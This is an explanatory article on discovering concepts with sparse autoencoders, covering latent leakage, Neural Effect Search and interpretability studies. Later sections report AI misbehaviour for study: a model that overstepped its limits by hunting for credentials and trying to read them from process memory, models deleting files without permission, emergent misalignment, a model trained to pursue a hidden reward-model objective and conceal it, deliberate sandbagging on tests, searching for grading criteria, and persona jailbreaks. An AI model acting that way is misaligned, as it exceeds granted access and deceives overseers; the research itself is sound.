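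Carlson's framework is easy to preregister, because the same autoencoder can be used for many experiments. Carlson also argues that a researcher wouldn't gain much by trying several autoencoders and choosing among them, since different ones tend to learn similar latents. The choice of $k$ matters more. In the news experiment, raising $k$ from 1 to 5 increased the number of discoveries from 3 to 17, so a researcher who saw the 3 first would be tempted to increase $k$. Carlson recommends fixing $k$ in advance, or fixing a short list of values such as 1, 5 and 10 and reporting the smallest one at which each discovery appears. The reanalysis of the inflation experiments was not preregistered, and the original findings were already public.

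A preregistered plan is of limited use in discovery work because nobody can register a hypothesis they haven't thought of. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) proposes that researchers instead hand their data to a third party, who returns a random part of it. The third party keeps the rest, so the researchers aren't tempted to look at it early. They explore their part freely and revise the analysis in response to colleagues and referees. Once a journal accepts the paper, they run the final analysis on the held-out part and publish those results. In simulations with realistic settings, this method gave more statistical power than a preregistered plan, despite the smaller sample.

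Neither arrangement improves a poor measurement, because a model that misinterprets a description will make the same error on the held-out data. Correcting for the number of tests also doesn't help when latents are entangled, because the wrong latents can then really differ between the groups.

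## Why can a larger sample confirm the wrong latents?

A larger sample makes chance differences smaller, but it also lets a test detect smaller real ones. If latents are entangled, many of those real differences are misleading. Suppose a treatment makes ants groom each other more. One latent responds to grooming. Another responds mainly to ants near a wall, but also very slightly to grooming, so the treatment raises it a little. The test would miss this increase in a small trial but detect it in a large enough one. A researcher who reads the second latent's description would then wrongly conclude that the treatment sends ants to the wall.

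As a trial gets larger, or its effect stronger, the list of significant latents fills up with ones that mostly represent something other than that effect. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, call this the paradox of exploratory causal inference. Neither the Bonferroni correction nor held-out data helps, because the differences in these latents aren't due to chance.

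### Why every leak becomes significant

Suppose the treatment changes $r$ concepts. Its effect on latent $j$ is

$$\tau_j = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \tau^Y_k \, v_{kj}$$

where $\tau^Y_k$ is the treatment's effect on concept $k$ and $v_{kj}$ is how strongly the latent responds to that concept. Ideally, each concept would have one latent with a large $v_{kj}$, and all the others would be zero. In a real autoencoder many are small but not zero, and Mencattini and colleagues call this leakage.

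With $n$ participants, the test statistic for the latent approximately follows a normal distribution:

$$t_j \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\tau_j}{\sigma},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ reflects how noisy the latent is. The latent passes if $|t_j|$ exceeds a cutoff, which under the Bonferroni correction grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ for $m$ latents. The cutoff is about 4.6 for 10,000 latents and 5.5 for a million. It doesn't depend on $n$, while the expected statistic grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so any latent with a nonzero effect eventually passes. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the chance of all such latents passing approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A companion theorem gives the same result for a fixed sample and a growing effect.

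They illustrate this with a simulation in which the treatment raises a normally distributed outcome by $\tau$. One latent equals the outcome, and every other latent is random noise plus 0.01 times the outcome. Increasing either $n$ or $\tau$ eventually made all the latents significant, with or without a multiple-testing correction. The table covers the case of 10,000 latents, an effect of one standard deviation and a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

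| Participants | Expected statistic, main latent | Expected statistic, leaky latent | Leaky latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | fewer than 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | fewer than 1 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 1.6 | about 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | about 6,700 |
| 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | all 9,999 |

Few trials have a million participants, but a leak of 0.01 is also very small. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the leak, so larger leaks need far fewer participants. A latent that responds a tenth as strongly as the main one has a 50% chance of passing with about 8,300 participants, or with about 330 if the treatment effect is five times as large.

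None of these results is a false discovery in the statistical sense, because the treatment changed every latent on the list. A study can therefore control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate perfectly and still produce a list in which nearly every latent is misleading.

### Neural Effect Search

The proposed remedy is a procedure called Neural Effect Search (NES), which selects one latent at a time.

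1. Test every latent for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Among those that pass, keep only the one with the largest effect.
3. Test the remaining latents again, adjusting for the ones already kept.
4. Repeat until no latent passes.

To adjust for a kept latent, researchers split all the participants at its median activation, ignoring which group they belong to. They compare treated and control participants within each half and average the results:

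$$\hat{\tau}_j = \sum_{g} w_g \left(\bar{Z}_{j,1g} - \bar{Z}_{j,0g}\right)$$

The two averages are latent $j$'s mean activation among treated and control participants in subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ is the subgroup's share of the sample. Each additional latent that is kept splits the subgroups again. An optional step first subtracts the part of latent $j$'s activation that the kept latents predict, using a separate regression for each group. This improved precision in small samples.

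Suppose a treatment raises the share of people wearing hats from 30% to 70%, and one latent is active exactly when there is a hat in the picture. A second latent, for outdoor scenes, averages 0.2 on pictures with hats and 0.1 on the rest. It therefore averages 0.17 in the treated group and 0.13 in the control group, a difference that would be statistically significant in a large trial. But it averages 0.2 in both groups among pictures with hats, and 0.1 in both among pictures without, so the treatment's effect on it is zero after the adjustment. If the treatment also affected glasses, a latent for glasses would still differ between the treated and control groups within each subgroup, so NES would pick it next.

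The adjustment removes the outdoor latent's effect completely because the hat latent is perfect. If the hat latent missed a fifth of the hats, the pictures on which it was inactive would include more hats in the treated group than in the control group. The outdoor latent would then keep an adjusted effect of about 0.014, roughly a third of the original 0.04, and a large enough trial would detect it. Adjusting for an imperfect latent therefore only increases the sample size at which the paradox appears.

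Adjusting for a latent can also remove effects researchers want to know about. If treated ants walk less because they spend the time grooming, adjusting for a grooming latent will hide the change in walking that the treatment caused.

Splitting people by something the treatment has changed can also introduce collider bias, where the groups differ in a way the treatment didn't cause. Suppose smiling people wear glasses more often, and the treatment also makes people more likely to wear them. Among people with glasses, smiling may then be more common in the control group, because treated people had another reason to wear them. A latent for smiling would differ between the groups even if the treatment never affected smiling.

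### What the consistency theorem assumes

Mencattini and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, NES returns exactly one latent for each affected concept with a probability approaching 1. Besides a properly randomized trial, in which one participant's treatment doesn't affect another, the proof needs three assumptions:

- **Sufficiency.** Different combinations of effects on the concepts must produce different patterns of effects on the latents. If two concepts always moved the latents in the same proportions, nothing could separate them.
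- **Alignment.** Each affected concept must have its own principal latent, which responds to it more strongly than to any other affected concept. The largest treatment effect among all latents must also belong to a principal latent, not to one that adds up leaks from several concepts.
- **Clean adjustment.** Adjusting for the kept latents must remove the contribution of their concepts, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The strongest principal latent must stand out from the rest by more than $2\varepsilon$, and once NES has found every concept, the error from conditioning on the kept latents must be exactly zero.

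The last assumption rules out the imperfect hat latent. Without this assumption, the search might never stop at the right place in a very large trial. The theorem's conclusion is also slightly too strong. At a fixed 5% significance level, the final round has up to a 5% chance of picking a latent by luck, however large the sample is. The probability of a correct result therefore approaches a value between 95% and 100%, unless researchers lower the significance level as the sample grows.

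Researchers can't check these assumptions without labels for the affected concepts, and if they had those labels, they would hardly need the search.

### Simulated trials with real photographs

Mencattini and colleagues tested NES in simulated trials, where the right answer is known. They used CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. In each trial, a coin flip decided whether each unit was treated, and treatment made glasses and hats more likely. Each unit then received a random photograph that matched its attributes. The image model SigLIP converted the photographs into embeddings, which a TopK autoencoder converted into 9,216 latents.

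For each attribute, the correct answer was the single latent that best identified it. The best hat latent had an F1 of 0.841 and the best glasses latent had an F1 of 0.748. Many other latents responded weakly.

As the sample or the effect grew, every method eventually returned both correct latents. But the ordinary tests also returned more and more of the tail, so their precision fell sharply, whether or not they corrected for the number of latents. NES's precision stayed high. The ordinary tests' precision fell in trials of at most a few thousand units, so the leaks in this autoencoder must be much larger than 0.01.

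Even when each method was told that there were exactly two effects, the ordinary tests found the stronger one and then usually picked another latent affected by leakage from it. Neither their precision nor their recall rose above 0.5. NES found both effects most of the time. In a drug trial, the same mistake could lead researchers to report several versions of the main benefit and miss a rare side effect.

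A lasso that predicted the treatment from the latents did slightly better than the ordinary tests with plenty of data, but its precision was still poor. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the selection step in HypotheSAEs, which also uses a lasso.

NES isn't always the best choice. With only 30 units, or an effect of 0.1, the leaks are too small to detect, so the paradox doesn't arise. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that researchers might prefer an uncorrected test in these cases, or take the latents with the largest differences. Both methods give more candidates, but more of them are false. When the treatment had no effect, NES and the corrected tests returned almost nothing, while the uncorrected test returned spurious latents.

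The assumptions held better for some image models and autoencoders than for others. The table includes a JumpReLU autoencoder, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold.

| Image model and autoencoder | Best hat latent (F1) | Best glasses latent (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, TopK | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.431 | 0.594 |
| SigLIP, JumpReLU | 0.273 | 0.425 |

With DINOv2, three latents shared the concept of a hat, yet NES did about as well as before, so it can tolerate some violation of the assumptions. With JumpReLU, no latent represented hats. The best one seemed to respond to anything above a person's head, including text in the background. Mencattini and colleagues regard any analysis with this autoencoder as invalid. They could see the problem only because the photographs had labels, which a researcher exploring a new trial would not have.

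The benchmark also defines mistakes strictly. If hats are more common on men in the photographs, a treatment that adds hats also adds men, but a method that returned a latent for men would lose precision. The benchmark tests collider bias only partly. Smiling influences glasses in most of the simulations, but when the effect is 0.6, the size used to check unequal treatment groups, the formulas give smiling and unsmiling people the same chance of wearing glasses.

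### The ant trial

The real trial comes from *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2024), which studied how garden ants protect their colony from disease by picking particles off each other with their mouthparts. The researchers put three ants in a small dish, applied one of two types of microparticle to one of them at random, and filmed the other two for ten minutes. They filmed five batches of nine dishes and discarded one video because an ant's leg got stuck during colour-coding. That left 44 videos, 24 with one type of particle and 20 with the other. Three observers who didn't know the treatments marked every episode of grooming.

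Biologists usually choose which behaviours to mark based on earlier studies, so they may overlook others. To see what would emerge without that choice, Mencattini and colleagues ran the frames through DINOv2 and trained an autoencoder with 4,608 latents on the results. They then applied NES without using the observers' marks, and it returned two latents.

One latent was active on clips of grooming. Its F1 against the observers' marks was 0.398, the highest of all 4,608 latents. That score is low enough that the latent must have missed most of the grooming, been active mostly on frames without it, or both. The ranking is more impressive, because a latent picked at random had a 1 in 4,608 chance of being the best match. Human marks had already shown that the particles affected grooming, so the search recovered a known effect.

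The other latent tracked a black mark on the background, with an F1 of 0.568, again the highest of all. The mark was visible in the top-left dish in the first four batches, and all four of those dishes happened to receive the same treatment, which has a one in eight chance of happening if a fair coin decides each treatment.

Mencattini and colleagues dropped the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small. With 44 videos and 4,608 latents, the correction would require the groups to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, while 0.6 is enough without it. But without the correction, about 230 latents should pass the first round by chance even if the treatment does nothing, so a latent returned by NES is almost no evidence of an effect. The support for the grooming result comes from its match with the human marks.

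The background mark illustrates this problem. A latent active in exactly those four videos would have a p-value of about 0.04, which passes the uncorrected test but is far above the corrected threshold of 0.00001. It is also surprising that the search stopped after two latents, since more should pass by chance in every round unless the latents are very strongly correlated. The unit of analysis is unclear too, because the paper gives the sample size as 44 videos but its appendix describes the values for single frames as the units tested. Frames from the same video are far from independent, and treating them as independent would make the p-values much too small.

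Mencattini and colleagues count finding the mark as a strength. The difference in the videos was real, and knowing about it could help biologists design the next trial. But microparticles can't cause a mark on the floor, so biologists can't learn anything about ants from it. Randomization balances such differences only on average. A larger trial with fresh assignments would probably have removed the imbalance, but it would have made leakage easier to detect. A biologist could dismiss the mark immediately, but a slight difference in lighting or time of day would be harder to recognise.

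For now, Mencattini and colleagues recommend NES only as "a rescue system for hypotheses" that the scientists running a trial "may have missed". They don't treat the effect on the latent as an estimate of the effect on grooming, because the latent matches grooming only imperfectly. To get that estimate, researchers still have to define the behaviour, label it in the videos and compare the groups.

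Because labelling is expensive, researchers may label only a few videos and train a model to label the rest. Cadei and colleagues tested this approach on the ant data with 6,480 models. Some models with a balanced accuracy above 95% still misjudged the treatment effect by up to half, because their mistakes were unevenly distributed between the two groups. Labelling randomly chosen videos, instead of videos from one batch or one position under the camera, reduced the bias, especially when labels were few.

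## How have candidates found inside a model been confirmed by probes and interventions?

In the ant trial, Mencattini and colleagues could check a latent against human labels. Researchers studying the inside of a neural network rarely have such labels. Their advantage is that they can run a model twice on the same input, change one thing the second time, and see whether the output changes as expected if the candidate is correct.

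### Horses with a source tag

An early study of image classifiers used clustering instead of an SAE. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both scored well at recognizing horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs.

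To find out which pixels each model relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. At the end, each pixel has a relevance score, and the scores add up to the output. Displaying the scores as colours produces a heatmap.

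Thousands of heatmaps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them to the same size, clustered them, and looked at the groups that stood out. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. The relevant pixels showed a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, one for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape, the relevant pixels were on a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

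Researchers tested the tag's influence by editing the pictures. Cutting it out greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that a picture showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is convincing evidence because removing and adding the tag both changed the classifier's output, and the neural network serves as a control. The test also avoids the problem of descriptions, since anyone can see what the tag is. But most horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognized many of them by something else, such as the hurdles.

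The researchers first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, and the clusters then showed it again. Clustering also revealed a flaw in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. The network takes only square inputs, so the photographs had padding along their borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

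### Names a model recognizes

A language model with no information about a person sometimes invents a birthplace for them and sometimes declines to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that might influence which it does. They used SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma 2 without labels.

They did use labels to narrow down the latents. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If it got at least two facts right about an entity, they counted the entity as known, and if it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown. They dropped the cases in between. For each latent $j$ and type of entity $t$, they measured the share of known and unknown entities on which the latent was active, and chose the latent that achieved

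$$\max_j \, \min_t \left( f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} \right)$$

The minimum favours latents that work for all four types, since a latent that separates known from unknown entities only for songs gets a low score. Swapping the two terms gives the best latent for unknown entities. Latents active on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded.

The resulting "known" latent is active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" latent is active on Michael Joordan and *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As the researchers had predicted, the unknown latents were active more often on these songs and the known latents less often.

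Next, they steered the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown latent's direction made the model refuse almost every question. Adding the known latent's direction reduced refusals only slightly, though the model invented some answers, such as a date of birth for a made-up baseball player called Wilson Brown. For comparison, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

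They also removed the unknown direction $d$ from every weight matrix $W$ that could write to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d\, d^{\top}$$

Removing the direction made the model refuse much less often. This is better evidence than steering that the model normally uses the direction. Steering added a vector about twice as large as the activations themselves, which could push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, while removal only takes away something already there. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

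These tests leave the meaning of the latent somewhat open. A model can recall more about famous people and films, but it has also seen their names more often, so the latent could respond to unfamiliar names rather than to missing knowledge. New songs don't separate the two, because their titles are unfamiliar and the model also lacks facts about them. The comparison with random latents also doesn't show whether the SAE was needed, since the researchers had labels for known and unknown entities and could have calculated a direction directly from those.

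A second experiment is more favorable to the SAE. The researchers searched for latents whose activation differed between correct and wrong answers when the chat model did answer. The best one for Gemma 2B separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, the same latent was active on passages about a fire whose cause was under investigation and a patient whose condition police had not disclosed, although it had not been selected for that. A probe trained on correct and wrong answers would have given a score, but no examples to suggest what the score means.

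### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so a model could improvise most of a rhyming line and choose a word that rhymes only when it reaches the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

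They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. This relative of the SAE learns to reproduce part of the model's computation instead of its own input. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the active latents and the estimated strength of each one's effect on the others and on the output. They then removed the unimportant parts of the graph and grouped the remaining latents by hand.

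Contrary to what Lindsey and colleagues expected, the graph showed that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since the graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, they used it to form hypotheses, which they then tested on the model itself. They fixed the names and groupings of the latents before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust them to fit.

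Suppressing the "rabbit" latents led the model towards ending the line with "habit", and the model changed the earlier words to fit. Suppressing the latents for both words and adding one for "green", found in another poem, also changed the ending when done at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the latent for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

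The 70% result shows that these latents can determine the end of a line, but it gives less evidence of how often the model plans by itself. The added words often didn't rhyme, so the intervention overrode the rhyme that a real plan would respect. After a line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote one ending in "verdant green". The experiments on the rabbit couplet are closer to the model's normal behaviour, because the researchers suppressed something that was already active. They found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some plans. They also caution that their published cases are successes, and that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

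A year later, another team at Anthropic got a similar result with a different method and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The description takes the place of the latents. At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings.

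### Latents that grow stronger when a model turns malicious

A chat model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o with several kinds of bad training data, including wrong advice on health, law and car repair. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the car repair advice suggested robbing a bank.

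To find out what fine-tuning had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents that had already been trained on GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers, then narrowed down the latents in steps.

| Step | Latents left | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Train the SAE | 2.1 million | No selection |
| Compare activations before and after fine-tuning | 1,000 | Largest average increase |
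| Steer the original model with each at one fixed strength | 40 | Most malicious answers |
| Steer again, adjusting the strength for each latent | 10 | Most malicious answers, with at most 10% of answers incoherent |

Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten latents only after that, using the texts that activated each one most. The latent with the largest effect was active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character without limits. They call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

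Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned fine-tuned models made them less malicious. The second result is the better test because the researchers hadn't chosen the latents for their ability to repair the fine-tuned models. They had chosen them for their effect on the original model, so a large effect there was to some extent guaranteed. However, both tests used the same 44 questions.

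They also tested why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the bad advice in every training set, and worse at predicting nearly all the good advice. Training on bad advice therefore rewards the model for activating the latent. The persona is also linked to many other kinds of bad behaviour, which could explain why narrow training has broad effects.

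The search depended on questions that were already known to reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone who read the top 100 descriptions could have noticed them without knowing about the malicious answers. But two of the ten latents ranked outside the top 1,000, and the researchers could not measure a latent's effect on a behaviour that nobody had yet identified.

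The latent might give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the models still gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The latent's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but gave no malicious answers to the same questions. Developers would need to know how often it rises after harmless training before they could rely on it. Its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others examined, but the researchers had used many of those same models to find the latent.

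Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case, because the behaviour was prominent, a language model could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the basic finding in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they used a similar method and found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misalignment close to the original levels.

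### Searching for a planted objective

None of these studies had a known answer to check their findings against. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study that did. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first read documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, so a team that noticed the chocolate in its recipes had found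 only one effect of that objective.

*AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark for such investigations, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, these three used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. The game shows that an investigation with full access can succeed, but not how much SAEs contributed, because the teams differed in several ways at once.

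Automated investigations give a clearer answer because researchers can run them many times with different tools. In a study by Bricken and colleagues that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, AI agents found the objective when they had an SAE trained on data that included the false documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left them out. A latent's most activating examples come from a collection of texts. If those texts describe the objective, the SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search for that description.

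Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version in 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigating agent and an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE didn't reliably help, whatever other tools the agent had. It showed latents for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model's errors. Agents with the new natural language descriptions of activations could find the objective even without the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

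Two of the researchers' choices favored the new method. They trained it at a layer where earlier work on this model had found a latent for reward-model bias, and a version trained at a later layer didn't mention the topic. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. An agent that could only search the text of the pretraining documents did well without either tool. It often typed "reward model" and found the false paper almost at once.

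Other auditing games also provide little support for SAEs. In *AuditBench*, the investigating agent did best with black-box tools, which only send prompts to a model and read its answers. The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later found that a latent described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active when one such model was taking a test than in ordinary chat, but this description is vague enough to fit an honest model too. They couldn't agree on whether SAEs would have helped.

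A planted objective makes success easy to judge, but it may not resemble one that arises by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results from such games can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that tools may help less with behaviours that occur naturally.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A 2026 Anthropic investigation, reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, examined why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before it appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language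 well before the model used it and hardly ever named another foreign language.

The model seemed to keep representing the user as really a speaker of another language. A possible cause was that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. This evidence doesn't depend on activations, so an error in the descriptions couldn't have produced it. A complete test would also retrain the model without the faulty examples and check that the language switching stops.

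SAEs had a larger role in the safety investigation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card, a report released with the model, describes a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and said so. When the user replied that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read the memory.

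Anthropic's researchers replayed the session many times while steering with this latent. As expected, weakening it stopped the model's search, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Unexpectedly, strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. The researchers suggest that the latent represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong, and that the second dominates at high strength. The latent's description was reasonably accurate, but it wasn't enough to predict which way the behaviour would change.

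They also used latents to monitor training. They mostly started from concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and cheating, and added some latents they had noticed in earlier investigations. The system flagged a conversation if one of these latents was more active than in 99% of a reference sample. Claude then grouped the flagged conversations and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying. In one flagged conversation, the model searched for files that contained the grading criteria for its task. Here the SAE is used to find events rather than concepts, and people can confirm an event like this search by reading the conversation, even if the latent is mislabeled.

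Other parts of the investigation are harder to interpret. Steering with directions for calm and relaxed emotions made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more common, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. The researchers had built these directions from stories about characters who feel each emotion. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) objects that the researchers didn't report results from both the emotion directions and the SAE for the most important episodes. As the title suggests, the directions might reflect the kind of situation the model is in rather than anything like an emotion. Running both tools on the same episodes would help distinguish these two explanations.

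### Training a probe for a discovered concept

Once a discovery method has suggested a concept, researchers can set the latent aside and train a probe, which usually detects a known concept better. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the concept clearly enough that someone who has never seen the latent could apply it.
2. Collect examples with and without the concept, matched as closely as possible in other respects.
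3. Train the probe on the model's activations for these examples.
4. Test the probe on held-out examples, preferably from a different source, and compare it with the latent on the same examples.
5. To find out whether the model uses the information, steer or ablate along the probe's direction.

In the second step, the examples should include texts on which the latent is inactive. Otherwise, the probe will learn to reproduce the latent's behavior and miss whatever the latent misses. A language model can label a random sample of texts or write new examples.

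Wang and colleagues did the labelling and the comparison without training a probe. After noticing that the toxic persona latent was active on certain jailbreaks, they had a language model mark which of 15,000 jailbreak prompts ask a chatbot to adopt an unrestrained character. The latent's highest activation separated these prompts from 15,000 harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96. In a harder comparison, with other jailbreaks that are just as malicious but don't rely on a character, the AUC was 0.93. This supports the name "persona", since a latent for malicious requests in general should have done worse. A probe would hardly be worth training here because it could improve so little on these scores.

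Probes and discovery methods don't always agree. Anthropic used both to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The discovery method produced written descriptions of the model's activations, of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. The other method was a difference-in-means probe, trained on prompts that openly call a situation a test and prompts that describe the same situation without calling it one. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the descriptions.

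Either the descriptions or the probe could be wrong. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The probe learned from prompts that mention a test, so it may respond to talk of testing rather than to an unspoken suspicion of being tested. The researchers trusted conversations more when both methods flagged them, which is reasonable because the two methods are likely to make different mistakes. But they can't use this agreement to calculate how many cases both methods missed.

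They also tested the concept by intervening on an earlier version of the model. They built a direction for awareness of being tested from pairs of prompts and subtracted it during safety tests. The model then mentioned being tested less often and behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with harmful requests. Control directions built from pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller effects or none.

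Researchers also identified rhyme planning as a candidate concept using the transcoder, and others have since studied it without one. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering with a difference in average activations changed the planned rhyme in all 23 open-weight models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The probes could predict the coming rhyme from the end of the first line in all three families, and did so better in larger models.

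Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on a different prompt. If a model relies on the stored rhyme, patching in activations from another couplet should change how the line ends. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. In the others, the probe had found information that the model apparently didn't use at that point. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steering results. Steering can push an activation further than it would normally go, so it may change the rhyme even in a model that normally produces rhymes another way.

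## Does a latent that predicts a behaviour also control it?

A latent that predicts a behaviour often doesn't control it. Researchers usually pick latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then steer or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the evidence used to pick latents does not in general determine what the intervention will do, and measures how far the two diverge in four language models.

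### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues used FDFI to look for the latents behind such answers. This statistical method scores latents by how much they help predict an output, accounting for correlations among them. It selected 39 latents for questions about national languages.

Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit changed the activations a quarter as much, so the 23rd latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. On a prompt about Lebanon, ablating the top-ranked latent left the probability of "Arabic" at 0.448, and ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.462. None of these edits changed the model's top answer.

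Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results. Their selection rule allowed only tasks on which their own method for choosing latents had beaten FDFI, and only one combination of model and task met all its conditions. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Two ways to predict the effect of an edit

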